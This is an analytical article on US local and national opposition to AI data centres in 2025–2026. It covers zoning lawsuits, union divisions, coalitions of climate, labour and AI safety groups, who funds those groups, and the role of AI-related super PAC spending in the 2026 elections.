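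In February 2024 the court partly reversed the permit and told Google to account for climate change's effect on the aquifer. That September Google said it would restart the application with a design that used air cooling instead of water. The campaigners had changed how the company planned to build, which is rare. But air cooling tends to use more electricity, and the redesign did not affect what Google would do with the computers inside.

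According to The Next Web, Denmark has gone further by pausing new grid connections for data centres because of the strain on its electricity supply.

### How developers respond

TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that AI firms have begun suing local opponents and have already had some success.

A small community may give in to a developer's lawsuit before a court rules. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 2,300 residents, voted 4 to 1 against rezoning farmland for a huge data centre, the project over which the township's treasurer later received death threats. The developer, Related Digital, sued within days. Michigan law limits a community's power to exclude a type of land use altogether, and the company argued that the township had done so. The board settled the next month, allowing Related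 Digital to build in return for limits on the project and about $14 million for purposes such as fire services and farmland preservation.

The township probably got more than it would have without the board's vote. But the residents who wanted no data centre lost, even though their elected representatives had sided with them. Complete bans like those that voters passed in November may face the same legal argument in some states. Temporary moratoria and strict limits on noise and water are probably easier to defend.

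Companies have also made concessions, mainly on electricity. Fortune (2026) quotes a resident, Lorraine McAvoy, who complained that consumers, not the developer, pay for new infrastructure. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay utilities enough to cover the full cost of powering its data centres, and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. Other large companies signed a similar pledge at the White House in March. These promises address complaints like McAvoy's, but the companies can drop them later. South Dakota has made part of the idea binding, with two laws on who pays for the infrastructure that large data centres need.

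An essay in The Atlantic, which The Next Web summarises, argued that opposing data centres is good politics but not always good policy, because data centres can bring local economic benefits. A data centre may pay a large share of a small county's taxes but employ very few people once it is built, so the benefit to the county depends largely on whether officials have already given up the tax revenue.

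### Control over AI, or only over land?

Most opponents talk about land, water and money, according to the early Data Center Watch report and Gallup's polling. Egan, who writes for an industrial news service, compares them with people who opposed fracking, wind farms and power lines, and sees little hostility to technology itself. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and links them to years of campaigning by Black environmental organisers.

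If those reports are right, companies could satisfy many opponents without changing anything about AI, by building quiet data centres that use little water and pay for their own electricity.

There is some evidence that opponents of data centres are motivated by more than local effects. Denning lists AI's threat to jobs among the public's concerns about data centres. A petition against one proposed project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter of 2026, far more than a local dispute would normally attract. Only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, according to an advisory firm's report described in Fortune. That figure is limited evidence, because most Americans don't live near a data centre, whatever they think of them, and a person 50 miles away may still worry about electricity bills. But it does suggest that people are objecting to more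 than noise from a nearby site.

Fewer data centres could mean less AI. Companies need computing power to train and run models, and with so little vacant data-centre space, they can't easily replace what they lose. If enough places refused data centres, AI development would slow down even if the residents had never thought about superintelligence. Campaigners who want a slowdown therefore have a reason to support residents who object only because of water.

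But although residents can reduce the total computing capacity available, the company decides which uses of AI to cut. It could raise prices, limit free users or postpone a research project before it delayed its next frontier model. It can also build abroad, where the people affected may have less say. On current evidence, local campaigns give residents real control over land but at most a weak influence on the pace of AI.

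A federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tries to use control over data centre construction to secure rules on AI. It would halt construction of new AI data centres across the country until Congress passed national safeguards, including protections for workers and consumers. Companies could not avoid the ban by moving to another county, and they would have a strong reason to accept rules on AI so that they could build again. They could still build abroad or get more computing from their existing data centres. The bill also needs the approval of Congress, where town meetings like the one in Peculiar have very little influence.

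## Coalitions of labour, climate and AI safety groups

Unions, climate groups and AI safety groups have been trying to form coalitions since 2025. A few hundred residents can sway a town board, but a national law needs support in many congressional districts at once, and none of these groups has that alone.

The people these coalitions hope to unite have little in common. The Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum* describes a Texan pastor alarmed by a friend's relationship with an AI companion, an Idaho musician angry about copyright, and two Indiana farmers who tried to unseat three county officials over a data centre planned 300 yards from their home.

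| Partner | What it brings | What it usually wants |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Members, dues money and influence with Democrats | Jobs, pay and a say over AI at work |
| Climate groups | Trained organisers and local chapters | Less pollution and fossil fuel use |
| AI safety groups | Technical expertise and wealthy donors | Limits on very capable models |
| Residents | Local votes and an obvious stake in the outcome | No data centre nearby, or one on better terms |

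Each new partner gives a coalition more influence but also rules out some demands. A limit on the computing power used in training would please PauseAI but means little to a farmer worried about a data centre's effect on their well. A moratorium on data centres might suit both, but it drives away the construction unions. The demand that everyone can accept is often a principle, such as keeping humans in charge of AI, which a politician can endorse without committing to any action. Irreplaceable has postponed this problem by recruiting supporters first and leaving the shared federal agenda until 2027.

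### Four coalitions

In July 2025 more than 90 organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan to oppose the AI plan that the Trump administration was about to publish. Members listed by the AI Now Institute include the Service Employees International Union, the American Federation of Teachers, Friends of the Earth and the Consumer Federation of America. They agreed on broad aims, such as "shared prosperity", and left specific policies to each member. This let groups that work on immigration, children's safety and pollution join without negotiating, but the coalition gave Congress no common bill.

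*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 has a wider political range. It displays the logos of 42 organisations, including the teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, PauseAI, the Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, also signed. About 90 political and civic leaders met at a New Orleans hotel in January to produce the text, according to The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile account that draws on reporting by The Verge. *Strange bedfellows* (2026) points out that a secret founding meeting is in tension with the argument that a small group shouldn't decide AI's future in private. Privacy probably made it easier for political enemies to negotiate, but most of the public had no part in writing a declaration made on their behalf.

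The Stop Data Centers Coalition, which launched on 11 June 2026, demands a national halt to new data centres. More than 500 organisations backed the call, compared with about 230 for a similar one the year before. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) credits members with stopping at least a dozen projects in Indiana and helping to pass at least 17 local moratoria in North Carolina. Those successes came before the launch, so they show the members' strength but not yet what the coalition adds. The coalition promised to press Governor Kathy Hochul to sign New York's moratorium bill, and a month later she ordered a narrower pause. The coalition may have helped, but the legislature had passed the bill a week before the launch.

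Irreplaceable's 22 partners in the October walkout were mostly progressive groups. Four work mainly on climate or the environment, and only one, National Nurses United, is a union.

| Coalition | Members | Demand | Who runs it | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's AI Action Plan | More than 90 groups, mostly progressive | AI policy that serves the public, with details left to members | A loose alliance that AI Now helped to launch | No law or policy clearly due to it |
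| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Unions, faith groups, safety groups, left and right | Keep humans in charge of AI | No governing body for signatories | A wide range of endorsements |
| Stop Data Centers Coalition | More than 500 groups | A national halt to new data centres | A committee of eight organisations | Local wins by members, mostly before the launch |
| Walkout partners | 22 groups | Freeze AI | Irreplaceable | Small rallies across the country |

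The membership lists overlap little. Of the 42 organisations displayed on the declaration, five also joined the People's AI Action Plan, and only one of those five, the consumer group Public Citizen, was a partner in the walkout.

### What members commit

Signing a statement takes an organisation very little time or money. A partner's logo on the walkout's website doesn't show whether that partner sent people, paid for anything or only agreed to be listed. National Nurses United has more than 225,000 members. If one in 50 had joined the walkout, 4,500 nurses would have turned out, almost as many people as the highest rough estimate for the whole event.

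The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which is separate from the declaration despite the similar name, has a chief executive and an executive director, so it can keep working after the press conference. It has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, and its projects include coordinating policy and designing safer AI systems. Its steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, the Canadian research institute Mila, the philanthropic group Omidyar, Project Liberty and Ergo Impact. The committee includes no unions or residents' groups, which are the organisations best able to mobilise large numbers of people.

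The Stop Data Centers Coalition falls somewhere in between. Its committee includes groups that already employ organisers, and it offers local campaigns support and information. The number of members that contribute staff to campaigns outside their own state would be a better measure of its strength than the 500 signatures.

### How climate organisers came to AI

The Green New Deal Network, which brought together climate, labour and social justice groups, closed on 31 December 2025. With Trump in office and voters focused on the cost of living, it had little chance of winning the climate programme it was founded to promote. Yoder reports that its former campaigns director, Saul Levin, turned to campaigning against data centres and runs a group chat for about 350 opponents in 40 states.

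In October 2025, the Sunrise Movement, which made the Green New Deal famous by occupying Nancy Pelosi's office in 2018, decided to put opposition to the Trump administration ahead of any single issue (Bravender, 2025, *Climate group broadens its scope*). Its executive director, Aru Shiney-Ajay, warned that movements which stayed "siloed in single issues" would lose. Sunrise's local groups have since fought data centres in Dallas, Denver, Pittsburgh and Lansing. At the August sit-in at OpenAI's Washington office, a protester quoted by Common Dreams (2026) worried about both jobs after college and clean drinking water.

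Founders of the climate group 350.org have been especially prominent in the move to AI campaigning. Phil Aroneanu became executive director of Irreplaceable, and Jon Warnow took over Humans in Control in August 2026. Bill McKibben, the best known of them, still works mainly on climate, but his *A human environmentalism* (2026) lists pollution, lost jobs and the possible deaths of billions of people as good reasons to "pull the plug" on AI. According to Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026), Irreplaceable argues that the environmental and labour stories are the same because a few billionaires are gaining wealth and power in both.

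Climate groups have a direct reason to join these campaigns. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres could account for about a third of the growth in US electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, and companies are building gas plants to supply them. In June 2026 the climate group 350 Seattle joined a successful push for a data centre moratorium in Seattle, which the city council approved unanimously. Five proposed data centres there would have needed about a third as much power as the city uses on a typical day.

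Not all environmentalists want a halt, however. The Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Nature Conservancy did not sign the June letter to Congress calling for a national moratorium. The Sierra Club wants data centres to run on renewable energy. Thomas Meyer of Food & Water Watch replies that this may just take clean power from other users, and cites Amazon outbidding a utility in Washington state for a huge solar farm.

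Meyer's objection is strongest when the supply of clean power is fixed. If a company pays for new solar farms that nobody would otherwise have built, its data centre takes less clean power from other users. But a data centre run entirely on clean power could still train a dangerous model, so a clean-power agreement that satisfied the Sierra Club would not address the concerns of AI safety groups.

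### Why the construction unions want data centres

The deepest split is inside the labour movement. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), one of the largest members of the AFL-CIO federation, strongly supports data centres, while other unions fear the technology that the buildings will run. In the University of Cincinnati's *Growth of data centers and AI expose tensions in organized labor* (2026), labour-law professor Anne Lofaso says the federation has always had conflicting interests but calls this conflict "existential" because it is about jobs.

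Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, gives the unions' evidence:

- Data centres provide at least 40% of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in central Ohio, according to a union official there. For an electricians' local in the Washington area, the figure is at least half.
- A boilermakers' local in western Pennsylvania took on no apprentices for four years as power plants closed. It is now assembling a class of more than 200.
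- NABTU had a record number of members and apprentices in 2025.
- The plumbers' and pipefitters' union says its members work on more than 90% of US data centre projects.

Unions can have some members on nearly every data centre site without doing most of the work. A contractors' association suggested that union workers probably do about a third of data centre construction, as in commercial building generally. The boom has still clearly been good for these unions.

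Technology companies have encouraged the alliance. OpenAI and NABTU announced a partnership on labour standards and apprenticeships in March 2026, and Microsoft expanded its own partnership the next month. Google gave $10 million to a union-backed training programme for electricians. The companies get more of the skilled workers they need, and union members will defend their projects at council meetings when nobody else will.

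Union leaders also reject the complaint that the jobs are temporary. Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's building trades council, says that a construction career is "a string of temporary jobs". Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' union, argues that companies would keep building data centres even if his members refused the work.

Plautz (2026) reports in *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* that union opposition helped defeat bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania, and that unions in Virginia resisted the repeal of tax breaks. In Maine, unions had supported a study of possible restrictions but turned against the bill when legislators added a temporary ban. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers asks members across the country to campaign against moratoria.

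### The case against them

Critics reply that a data centre employs fewer people once it is finished, as Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs* notes. They add that neighbours live with it for decades and that other workers may lose jobs to the AI it runs. Wilkins, in *Off Center*, compares the alliance to the AFL-CIO's support for the Vietnam War and accuses the unions of forgetting whom they are fighting for. Some electricians also object, according to *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts*.

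Wilkins's charge is a little unfair, since a building trades union exists to find its members work. A stronger criticism is that McManus underestimates his own union. If companies are spending millions to train electricians and pipefitters because they can't find enough, they could not easily replace union workers who refused to build. A refusal might not stop construction, but it could slow the work and raise its cost.

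Outsiders disagree about how much the unions' opposition matters. Chief Organizer's *Data Centers and Building Trades* (2026) calls their threat to withhold support from Democratic candidates minor or non-existent in most places, because the building trades are a small part of the labour movement and both parties now question data centres. That may be right about elections, but a small group can decide the outcome in a legislature if a bill's sponsors need its approval, as happened in Colorado.

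### What would win them over

Colorado state senator Cathy Kipp proposed a bill with clean-energy requirements and other limits on data centres, then added tax incentives to gain union support. A coalition of unions called Climate Jobs Colorado still opposed it, arguing that developers would move to Wyoming and perhaps burn fossil fuels there. Kipp withdrew the bill in May 2026, telling Plautz, "We worked our butts off to give them what they said they wanted."

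Other compromises have done better. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, and union leaders wrote proposed standards that require developers to pay the prevailing local wage, submit training plans and create at least 200 construction jobs. New Jersey legislators quickly advanced a bill that ties tax breaks to wages or other labour terms, and 12 other states have similar conditions. In California, an electricians' union supports a bill that would speed up permits for data centres that meet labour and environmental standards and don't pass costs on to consumers.

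Construction unions tend to accept rules that improve the work and resist those that might reduce the amount of it. Labour standards can therefore win their support for regulation, but probably not for a moratorium. Kate Andrias, a law professor at Columbia University, points out that a data centre with good union jobs may still harm its neighbours, and wants residents and other workers' groups to take part in negotiations from the start.

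Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that the building trades should use public anger as leverage to demand safety, job protection and a share of the profits from AI companies. An AI company that needs a data centre quickly might pay a lot to avoid strikes. But a union would have to make these demands before construction began, because a signed agreement would usually rule out strikes.

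Opponents of data centres who want the building trades to accept a moratorium would need to offer them other construction work. This would be the most durable compromise, but few state legislatures could fund enough of it. NABTU's president credits the unions' growth partly to President Biden's subsidies for factories, energy efficiency and the power grid. The Trump administration has since cut spending on clean energy, which makes data centres harder for the unions to give up.

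### Present harms and extinction

Groups focused on AI's present harms often distrust those that warn of human extinction. They commonly complain that talk of a future catastrophe distracts from companies' responsibility for what their products already do. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* argues for organising around the economic interests of working people, many of whom can no longer afford a decent life. PauseAI, by contrast, describes its job as bringing the "catastrophic risk frame" into the mainstream.

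The dispute is partly about tactics. Everyday grievances attract more people, but those people may leave once a company agrees to pay the electricity bills. Members who fear extinction have a reason to stay until someone limits the models themselves.

The groups also differ on policy. Wrongful arrests based on facial recognition software and the dangers of superintelligence are separate problems, and banning one technology would not solve the problem caused by the other. But independent testing, whistleblower protection and legal liability could serve both groups, since each forces companies to answer for what they build. These are more promising common demands than a general promise to put people first.

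Some organisations try to address a wide range of concerns about AI. Humans in Control discusses jobs, scams and surveillance alongside catastrophe, but says openly that its ultimate goal is an international agreement. It also admits that grassroots pressure alone would not achieve that goal.

Critics suspect that such groups choose their messages cynically. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. Campaigners do test messages. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, for instance, lists among its projects campaigns with messages "proven to move people from concern to action".

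Testing which true concern interests people most is ordinary politics, and AI companies do it too. But it is misleading to collect signatures on a petition about water and then present them to Congress as support for a ban on superintelligence. A group can avoid this by stating its main demand on the petition, though fewer people may then sign.

### Left and right

Opposition to data centres has brought together people who rarely cooperate. Gallup found that 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans oppose building one in their area. In *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, Levy (2026) reports that conservative ranchers and farmers are on the same side as left-leaning environmental groups, mainly because of concerns about water and farmland.

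National organisations have found this harder. Humans First, which two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated in January 2026, began as a cross-party group with a left and a right wing. Dozens of New Yorkers attended its meeting in a church hall in March, where the speakers and organisers included Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon, and Jeremy Ornstein, formerly of the Sunrise Movement. A month later it became a conservative organisation led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Allen, who had wanted a non-partisan group, left the organisation.

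In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that the two sides used different language and worked in completely different ways. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* suggests another reason, which is that conservative critics had accused the group of being a front for the left. The two explanations are compatible. Kremer's strategy depends on persuading Trump, and she could hardly do that while sharing an organisation with people who wanted to remove him. Sunrise wants to halt his administration through mass non-cooperation.

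Local protesters have worked around the division. During a Humans First day of protest in summer 2026, more than 30 people marched against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. They included Democrats and Republicans, and most knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Before the march, some progressives had written to the local organiser, Renee Spaziani, with concerns about the group's politics. She hadn't known about Kremer's part in the January 2021 rally and wanted to talk about the data centre.

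An alliance like this is easiest when its members agree on one question, such as whether to approve a building. A federal AI law raises many more, including who would enforce it, and few Democrats or Republicans want to give that power to an agency the other party controls.

### Who pays for the campaigns?

Critics call a campaign "astroturf" if rich backers have made it look like a spontaneous movement. The charge against Humans First starts with the Center for AI Safety, which incubated the group and lent it money. The group had not repaid the loan by August 2026, and Kremer would not tell Transformer how much it was. By early 2024 the centre had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving also funds Transformer.

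Open Philanthropy grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI. Jordan Schachtel, publisher of The Dossier, calls Humans First a vehicle for selling that movement's regulations, and censorship, to conservatives. Berrien adds in *Fake MAGA?* that Humans First used a left-wing network to set up protests.

Kremer replies that Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that she hadn't heard of effective altruism until recently. Her conservative record makes it hard to believe she is secretly working for progressives. But her reply doesn't settle where the start-up money came from, and publishing the terms of the loan would help.

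There is therefore good evidence that professionals founded Humans First, but only weak evidence that its supporters are fake. A political consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that the protesters in one of its photographs were AI-generated, and the people in Kenilworth were plainly there because of the data centre. Critics have a stronger case when they question how the organisation uses such crowds. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists signed its letter asking him to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release, a policy that people marching against a data centre do not necessarily support.

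Irreplaceable faces similar questions. *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* (Wise, 2026) reports that Irreplaceable has not named its donors, that Ornstein works for both it and the Center for AI Safety, and that the founder of a fellowship for AI safety communicators described it as originating from the Center. If that is right, one safety organisation helped start groups on both the left and the right, which makes the movement look broader than its circle of founders.

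Wise also objects that Irreplaceable paid organisers $2,000 a week. Unions and climate groups pay organisers too, and the sums here were modest. According to the job advertisement, each organiser would cover about a dozen campuses, so the 100 colleges Irreplaceable hoped to reach would take nine people and cost $18,000 a week.

The broader accusation is that rich donors direct the whole field. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with human extinction and calls them a "top down" movement, according to Fortune (2025). Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replies that they are fragmented and often disagree. Some of these groups fund safety research inside the AI companies that others want to shut down, which would be odd if they were centrally directed. PauseAI says a lack of money is holding it back.

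Humans in Control accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies but not from their founders or top executives, a rule that other groups could copy. The rule leaves a gap, since an early employee with valuable shares may have as much at stake as an executive, but supporters can at least see that gap. The group also proposes to judge whether it has become a real movement by whether volunteers keep running their own teams without close direction from paid staff, which is a good test.

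Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* reports that Build American AI, a pro-industry group, offered a mailing list it had built mostly through paid advertisements as evidence of "grassroots" activism. The group had received $500,000 by the end of 2025 from Leading the Future, a political committee whose donors include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

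## Elections and campaign money

Leading the Future, the committee that helped to fund Build American AI, raised more than $100 million to elect candidates who would regulate AI lightly. Groups that want stricter rules have spent tens of millions of dollars. In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats who had campaigned against data centres won in several states that Republicans had long controlled. Analysts disagree about how much the issue of data centres contributed to these wins.

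### From votes to influence

A movement can endorse candidates, send volunteers door to door to persuade people and remind them to vote, and pay for advertising. These efforts have the most effect in a primary, where voters choose a party's candidate, because turnout is low and the contenders often agree on most issues. According to the Sunrise Movement's *Sunrise announces primary election plans*, the group backed more primary candidates in 2026 than ever before, partly because so many retiring politicians had left seats open.

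No movement can campaign in every district, but politicians notice who loses in other districts. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, says AI companies' election spending is partly meant to work this way, as a signal to other politicians.

The signal depends on why people think the candidate lost. A senator who thinks a colleague lost because of grocery prices has no reason to change position on AI. Both sides therefore have a stake in how people explain an election as well as who wins it.

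### Why a common worry may move few votes

An issue can change a person's vote only if the candidates differ on it and it outweighs all the person's reasons for staying with their first choice. If both candidates oppose a data centre, even a voter who cares about nothing else has no reason to switch.

Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district and 3% of them, or 9,000, care most about data centres. Half of those would have voted anyway for the candidate who opposes data centres. If one in five of the other 4,500 switches to that candidate, the candidate gains 900 votes and the opponent loses 900, so the margin changes by 1,800 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. That would change the result only in a very close race.

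The 3% figure comes from an October 2026 NBC News poll in which voters named the most important issue facing the country. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites it, along with exit polls in which a majority called data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. These results are compatible because a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue. Earlier in the year the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance faster than any other but still ranked 29th.

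Data centres can also affect votes through the cost of living, the top concern in the NBC poll. Someone who blames a data centre for their electricity bill may still tell the pollster "prices". So 3% probably understates the influence of data centres, while the exit polls overstate it. Neither figure measures concern about superintelligence, which a voter can fear without objecting to data centres.

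### An early test in Georgia

Georgia's Public Service Commission decides what the state's main electricity company, Georgia Power, may charge and build. In November 2025 two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, each unseated a Republican commissioner with more than 60% of the vote. Democrats had not won a statewide election for a state office in Georgia since 2006. Household bills had gone up repeatedly, and the challengers argued that families should not have to pay for power plants that data centres needed.

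The result encouraged opponents of data centres elsewhere, but the Democrats were also helped by low turnout, local elections in Atlanta and other cities that lean Democratic, and the party's strong results across the country that day. A voter could also have been angry about bills without thinking about AI.

Republicans kept a three-to-two majority on the commission. The new members took their seats too late to vote on the biggest pending decision. In December, the old commission unanimously approved a huge expansion of Georgia Power's generating capacity, mostly to supply data centres.

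### Who funds the AI super PACs

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That total excludes spending by nonprofit groups that don't have to name their donors.

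| Group | Main known backers | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light rules, set nationally, that override state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm, and Dario Amodei ($1 million) | Stronger safeguards |
| Guardrails Alliance | Tech employees, unions and parents (about $5 million at launch) | Regulation of AI, and less political power for tech companies |
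| You Can Push Back | The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen | Regulation of AI |

Leading the Future and Public First are not grassroots organisations. Investors and AI executives fund Leading the Future, and two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, launched Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money to Public First's nonprofit arm on condition that it not be spent on elections. The condition may matter little, because a gift that covers a group's other costs leaves it more money to spend on campaigning.

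Guardrails Alliance is harder to classify, but it is fairer to call it a professional campaign with some grassroots funding than a grassroots campaign. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) reports that two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, run it and hoped to raise $15 million. Its money comes from a wider group of people than the other committees' does. But donors to a super PAC get no vote on which candidates it supports, and advertising doesn't need volunteers.

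It would take 250,000 people giving $100 each to match Andreessen's $25 million alone. But by late June the groups that favour regulation had outspent Leading the Future and its allies, by nearly $28 million to $22 million, largely because of one race in Manhattan.

### Alex Bores's primary

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member and former computer engineer, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to disclose how they manage safety. In 2026 he ran for an open seat in Congress in New York's 12th district, which is so Democratic that the party's primary on 23 June would effectively decide the race.

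Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Newsday (2026) reported his warning that such attacks would deter other politicians from regulating AI. Groups that favour regulation spent about $19.3 million supporting him, more than twice as much as Leading the Future spent. Most of that came from Public First, and $250,000 came from Guardrails Alliance. One of Bores's own advertisements featured the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who, they say, killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

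Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35.0% to 39.1%, according to the Associated Press count in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Lasher had other advantages. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had chosen him as his successor, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him.

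Lasher also supported AI regulation, so his win does not show that voters rejected it. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

It is also unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin thinks the backlash brought Bores close to winning. But Bores also had $19.3 million of outside help and months of publicity, so his result doesn't show whether he would have done better or worse without the attacks.

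The race shows that a candidate known for regulating AI could come close in a Manhattan Democratic primary, and that outspending the industry was not enough to win it. Any effect on other politicians will be seen only in what they do later. In a hopeful sign for regulation the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won a race for Utah's state senate. But in a Republican primary for Congress in Utah, Karianne Lisonbee tried to make a huge proposed data centre the central issue and lost to the incumbent, Blake Moore.

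### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and took at least five governorships from Republicans, in Texas, Georgia, Iowa, Nevada and Ohio. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the winners in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had promised to pause every data centre project in the state. Voters also sided against data centres in that day's local ballot measures on them.

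In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline" in advertisements. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after accusing him of giving away $2.5 billion to the companies behind a huge data centre.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies used messages about holding tech companies to account, but found only two advertisements with such messages between 2020 and 2024. The group wants Democrats to keep attacking the industry, so it has a reason to stress the trend, but Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) also reported that Democratic campaigns and their allies put $140 million into advertising against data centres. That is well above the AI super PACs' total spending.

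At first sight, candidates backed by AI money did badly. This table draws mainly on a list of competitive races in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: about $1 million for the Republican | Democrat |
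| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican, in the primary | Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican. You Can Push Back: $977,000 for the Democrat, in the primary | Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican, in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Democrat |
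| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for the Republican, in the primary | Republican, over an independent |

Every Democrat in the table won, no matter who had paid for the Republican's advertisements. The candidate Public First backed in Alabama lost, as did the one Leading the Future backed in South Carolina. Party explains these results better than AI money does, so they don't show that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's side.

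Headlines about the AI industry's losses also counted crypto money. White found that crypto and AI groups together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio.

Leading the Future largely avoided competitive races in the autumn. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A group can build a high win rate by backing safe candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, a crypto network that supported the winner in 86 of 93 races but in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Money spent on safe candidates may still buy goodwill from people who will write the laws.

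The industry's retreat may be the best evidence that public anger had some effect. Leading the Future had more than $20 million left at the end, enough to fight more close races. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Did data centres change the result?

Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". That figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. Republicans were generally much keener on data centres than Democrats, so in a good year for Democrats many of the losers would be boosters whatever voters thought about AI.

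Democrats had a good year for other reasons too. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm swing against the president's party, though he also thinks few people expected a victory on this scale.

Humans First, the conservative group that opposes data centres, made the most careful attempt to isolate their effect on voting. It compared 1,540 counties in 16 states. Counties with large data centres moved 2.2 percentage points further towards the Democrats than other counties in the same state, and the pattern held in 14 of the 16 states, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026).

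Data centres tend to go to particular kinds of place, such as growing suburbs, so the group also looked at counties that had only proposed projects and that Donald Trump had won by at least 20 points in 2024. After it adjusted for past votes, recent voting trends, population, race and how rural each county was, the gap was 1.1 points.

In strongly Republican counties that already had large data centres, the Republican vote fell by an extra 1.1%, while the Democratic vote did not change significantly. This suggests that some Republicans stayed at home and few switched sides. Humans First acknowledges that the analysis shows an association but does not prove a cause. The group campaigns on the issue and wants Republicans to fear the issue's effect on their vote.

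Even the larger figure, an extra shift of 2.2 points in counties with data centres, would move a statewide result by only about 0.7 points if a third of the state's voters lived in those counties. But the true effect could be larger, since comparing counties misses anything that influences voters across the whole state, such as a television campaign.

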